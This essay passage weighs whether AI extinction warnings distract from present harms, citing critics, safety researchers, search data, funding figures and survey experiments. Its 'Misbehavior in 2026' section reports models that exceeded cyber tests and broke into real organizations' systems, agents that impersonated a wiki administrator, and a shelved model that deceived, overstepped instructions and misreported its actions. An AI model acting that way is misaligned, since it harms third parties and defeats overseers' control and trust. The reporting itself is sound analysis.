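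Brennan thinks the real dispute between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. People who believe AI might drive humanity extinct in 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change. But Torres also expects advanced technology to cause a global catastrophe if development continues at its current pace, and supports a moratorium on AI research. Bender, by contrast, said in May 2026 that artificial superintelligence is "never gonna happen". So the critics of extinction warnings disagree among themselves about as sharply as Yudkowsky and Andreessen do. Because Brennan's essay deals mostly with Torres, it leaves Gebru's concern about who pays for AI research largely unanswered.

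### People or machines as the source of danger

Lazar and colleagues say the history of technology "suggests that the greatest risks come not from technology itself", but from people who use their control of it to gain power and wealth. They expect a "rogue human" using AI to do serious damage long before a rogue AI could. People who fear extinction often compare AI to nuclear weapons, and Maréchal uses the comparison to make a similar point. She says everyone in the nuclear debate understands that people decide whether to use the bombs. In the AI debate, she says, the decisions are attributed to an imaginary machine and the people building AI avoid responsibility, which Hanna calls displacing accountability.

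The Sanders panel is a poor example of it. In a clip that Bender and Hanna play, Sanders says that the richest and most powerful people in the world are building "a runaway train with no brakes", which puts the blame on the builders. Bender concedes that the AI researcher David Krueger, a panelist, also sounded as if he held the companies responsible, and suspects that this won Sanders over.

Lazar and colleagues give no historical case for their claim. Hicks has one that only partly fits. British officials did seek power through computers at the expense of women workers, as Lazar and colleagues would expect, but they also ruined an industry they needed. In Hicks's history, the people in control of a technology are dangerous partly because they control it badly. This is closer to what AI safety researchers fear than the picture of a company that knows exactly what it is doing.

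Neither Hicks's case nor the wider record can show that people will always be the greater danger. Past technologies did not make plans, so their harms had to come from accidents or from people. The dispute is about whether AI will be different.

### How Hicks is connected to these critics

Hicks cites Bender's work, but Hicks's connection to Gebru and Hanna seems to consist mainly of shared positions and platforms. On the podcast The Good Robot, Hicks named none of the three, and the episode's reading list contains only Hicks's own writing. The podcast has also had Bender and Hanna as guests, and one of its hosts, Kerry McInerney, works with the AI Now Institute. Paris Marx interviewed Hicks for the Tech Won't Save Us episode *How Britain Killed its Computing Industry w/ Mar Hicks* and Gebru for another episode, *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*. None of this shows that Hicks accepts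 the TESCREAL thesis or Bender's view of superintelligence.

Hicks contributes historical cases whose outcomes are known, with government files that show what the officials wanted. This kind of history also helps people who work with current systems. An interviewee told The Markup they had learned in the 1990s to store a person's gender in a database as a single zero or one, and named Hicks among the scholars who had taught them about technology and gender identity.

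Gebru, Torres, Crary and AlgorithmWatch describe the funders, which Hicks doesn't. Bender and Hanna add technical criticism, with mixed results. In May 2026 Hanna argued that a high score on SWE-bench, a test of coding ability, doesn't necessarily mean skill at real work. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI had already conceded much of this about the best-known version of the test, because models had seen some of the problems in training. In the same episode, Hanna also dismissed Krueger's statement that AI was writing almost all of the leading companies' code, but AI does now write most of it.

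Bender and Hanna come closest to Hicks's view when they don't discuss extinction. In an August 2026 episode of their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, they argue that chief executives who attribute layoffs to "AI innovation" are drawing attention away from job discrimination and the replacement of steady jobs with gig work. Hicks thinks executives want to replace workers mainly to keep power, and could agree with that argument without taking a position on existential risk.

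## Replies from AI safety researchers and the evidence on distraction

AI safety researchers usually answer the distraction argument by saying that people can worry about two things at once. Both claims are easy to assert, and in 2023 hardly anyone on either side offered evidence. Häggström treats whether warnings about extinction are a distraction as a question of fact. They might draw attention away from present harms, but they might also make people more curious about AI's effects on society in general. If enough of that curiosity extends to present harms, work on AI ethics benefits too.

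Häggström found that nearly all demands for the other community to be quiet come from the ethics side, though he had expected them from both. Safety researchers do rank the risks. Geoffrey Hinton has said that discrimination is a less serious threat than the possibility that machines will replace people as the dominant intelligence, but that it is happening now and needs an urgent response. Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres left out the second half of this statement when they quoted Hinton.

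### What people have measured

In December 2023, Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, published a study on the Effective Altruism Forum that compared five kinds of evidence from before and after that spring's warnings. Grunewald acknowledges working closer to the safety side.

The first kind of evidence is policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that talk of extinction distracts legislators, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". At Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month, however, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald counts this as some evidence that existential risk crowds out other concerns, but thinks an international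 summit will naturally favor global dangers.

For the second, Grunewald used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and those for Emily Bender by 0.4. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. He could not distinguish the effect on the other ten topics from zero. Grunewald calls the evidence weak, and the method relies on the surely false assumption that no hidden cause drives several of these searches at once.

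Critics of extinction warnings also kept gaining followers on Twitter. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden increase around the time of the warnings or soon after. But journalists may simply have wanted someone to respond to the extinction statement, and a critic's fame does not necessarily help the people they speak for.

The funding figures are more solid. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its support for Gebru's institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grunewald notes that foundations can take months to award a grant and longer to change their priorities. These grants therefore show only that funding did not collapse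 quickly. They are also small compared with the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety. Ethics groups could still be underfunded even if their funding is growing.

The last argument compares AI safety with environmentalism. People sometimes say that nobody accuses climate activists of distracting from habitat loss, so nobody should accuse AI safety researchers of distraction either. Grunewald doubts this reply, even though it favors his own side. He argues that hardly anyone would make the complaint about climate activists because very few environmentalists care only about current damage. He adds that perhaps someone should make it, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide.

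The evidence so far covers less than seven months after the extinction statement. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give a later example in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He had heard the warnings and still put present harms first. One of the paper's seven co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, but Newsom's decisions are a matter of public record.

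### The survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Separate groups read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter.

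The existential headlines, as intended, raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

One result favored the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in the third experiment, with a larger American sample, and found a rise of 0.11 that could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation from their figures, the true effect in that experiment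 was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a drop as big as the earlier one is unlikely.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are better evidence than the search data because they randomly assigned what participants read. But a rating scale lets people call everything serious, and the critics are worried about situations in which somebody has to choose. The experiments also measured opinion after a single reading of a few headlines, not after years of news. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a stronger claim than the experiments support in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, where he concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

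*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A senator's staff can prepare only so many hearings, and a doctoral student can write only one thesis. Nobody in this dispute seems to have tracked lobbyists' meetings or young researchers' careers to see what the warnings displaced. The critics are therefore probably wrong about the public's concern, but they may be right about institutions, which write the rules.

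### Misbehavior in 2026

Häggström thinks it matters more whether the danger is real than whether discussing it distracts from other problems, and Grunewald ends by saying that the argument over distraction itself draws attention away from that question. Any attention to the risk of extinction is wasted if the risk is negligible, but a substantial risk may deserve attention even if this sets back work on other problems somewhat.

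The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. He was answering a Nature editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". His principle is ordinary risk management, which engineers apply to dams. Applied without limit, it gives weight to the tiny probabilities that make strong longtermism hard to trust, so the case for AI safety is much better if the evidence shows more than a bare possibility of disaster.

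By 2026 there was such evidence, though not of anything close to extinction. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

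Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents. In each, a Claude model was told during an outside firm's test that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. The models then broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious.

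In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, the journalist Glyn Moody describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. The agents impersonated an administrator by registering the same name with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. Moody reports that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

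Moody also objects to the word "rogue", which he thinks treats software as a person and hides other important issues. He has a point, since people built these tests, switched off the safeguards and in four cases misconfigured the network. Hicks's complaint that companies test things on an unsuspecting public fits the incidents almost literally. But misconfiguration can't fully explain them, because the British institute intentionally provided internet access and the model still took unauthorized actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both the company's own security and the models, which it says were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

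In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company's head of safety systems cited high levels of deception and a willingness to exceed instructions without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could also fail to report its actions accurately.

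Safety researchers have long predicted this kind of behavior, and the incidents support that part of their theory. But the incidents do not show that any model has lasting aims of its own or could defeat a serious attempt to stop it, and a forecast of extinction depends on something like both.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review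 was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

Their reasoning should worry people more than their conclusion, because limited capability offers less protection as the models improve. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more private data. It too found the catastrophic risk low, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. In 2023 a critic could reasonably say that runaway AI would require a scientific advance nobody could foresee, but that is harder to say now. Whittaker's "ghost story" is a poor description of a problem that makes a company cancel a product, though nobody can yet use these findings to estimate the probability of extinction.

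### Who gains from the warnings

Swoboda and colleagues consider the charge that extinction warnings work as marketing and find no evidence that the warnings bring in investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth than the warnings are. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the warnings separately, so the charge is unproven but not refuted.

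The criticism fits some of the people who give warnings much better than others. Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly to criticize the company freely. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *DW11's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (DW11, 2026). No chief executive had signed at the time, though OpenAI's official account had shared the letter. Many of these employees presumably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown.

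The companies' own conduct is better evidence for the critics. The main evidence in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. The bill contained some good provisions but would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was unsure it would be better than no bill. He also reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One is that Anthropic, in a letter it later walked back, told Congress that the hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals.

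Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that some of these things were mistakes, but that the company had made large sacrifices for safety and could raise standards across the industry only as a leading company. A company can sincerely believe this and still write rules that suit it, which is close to what Lazar and colleagues feared in 2023. But Calvin and Mowshowitz, who attacked the bill, both take catastrophic risk seriously.

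*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals for regulating advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

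None of these is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Approval rules could also entrench the largest companies, which can best afford to comply. Still, a company that talked about extinction to escape regulation would be unlikely to want these rules. The liability provision might also help someone who is already being harmed, like the owner of that German wiki.

### Whether anyone has to choose

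Häggström sees AI ethics and AI safety as natural allies against a third camp, the accelerationists, who think the main danger is that excessive caution will delay AI's benefits. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2022 that AI companies "do not know how to control their AIs", just after users had tricked ChatGPT into producing racist slurs and drug recipes. People who want less racist software and people who want to prevent human extinction both need companies to gain that control. Häggström concedes to Torres that, until recently, safety researchers treated talk of slowing AI down as almost taboo because they feared looking like Luddites.

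The journalist Garrison Lovely made the argument in economic terms in the socialist magazine Jacobin in 2024. In his view, companies racing to make AI more powerful and profitable cause both the present harms and the extreme risks, so the real conflict is between those companies and everyone else. Hicks could accept most of this, having argued that venture capital rewards products released too early. But Hicks's best example is a government that wanted control rather than profit, so public ownership of AI would not necessarily prevent harms like those done to the women of the Machine Grades.

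Some longtermists have moved toward Hicks's subject. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group where MacAskill works, published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a few people could use AI to seize power in a country. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, and AI systems that obey one leader could replace them. Hicks describes the same check on power in the British data-entry staff whose strike halted a tax system, which they could not have done if machines had been entering the data.

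The two concerns still differ in scale. The Forethought report is about an extraordinary seizure of power, such as a coup, while Hicks writes mostly about power that employers and officials hold legally. For example, an employer can use software to take away all of a warehouse worker's bargaining power.

Hicks's remedies overlap with those of AI safety advocates more than their dispute suggests. Both want laws with an agency to enforce them, and both would stop some systems before people come to depend on them. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter, calls for an independent regulator with power to inspect AI companies, like the one the United States created for nuclear reactors. Swoboda and colleagues read the 2023 pause letter as applying the idea that people can decide not to build a dangerous machine. Such a pause makes no sense if AI is inevitable, so safety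 advocates also need Hicks's argument against inevitability.

Hicks wants to break up the largest companies to reduce their power. A safety researcher might oppose this, fearing that it would leave more companies racing one another, and prefer a few that inspectors can watch. There are also smaller conflicts. Swoboda and colleagues, who think the distraction argument mostly fails, admit that cleaning bias and toxic material out of training data may be a priority for reducing present harms but do little against existential risk. How engineers should spend their time depends a good deal on whether dangerous systems are three years away or thirty.

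The harder disagreement is over who should decide. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review and to redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, but it still set the terms on which outsiders got their information. Government evaluators with legal powers would be an improvement, and safety advocates tend not to ask for much more. Hicks also wants the people on whom the systems will be used to have a say, because an evaluator looking for misalignment checks whether a model does what its developers and users intend. A rental applicant may have most to fear from a model that rejects people exactly as the landlord intends.
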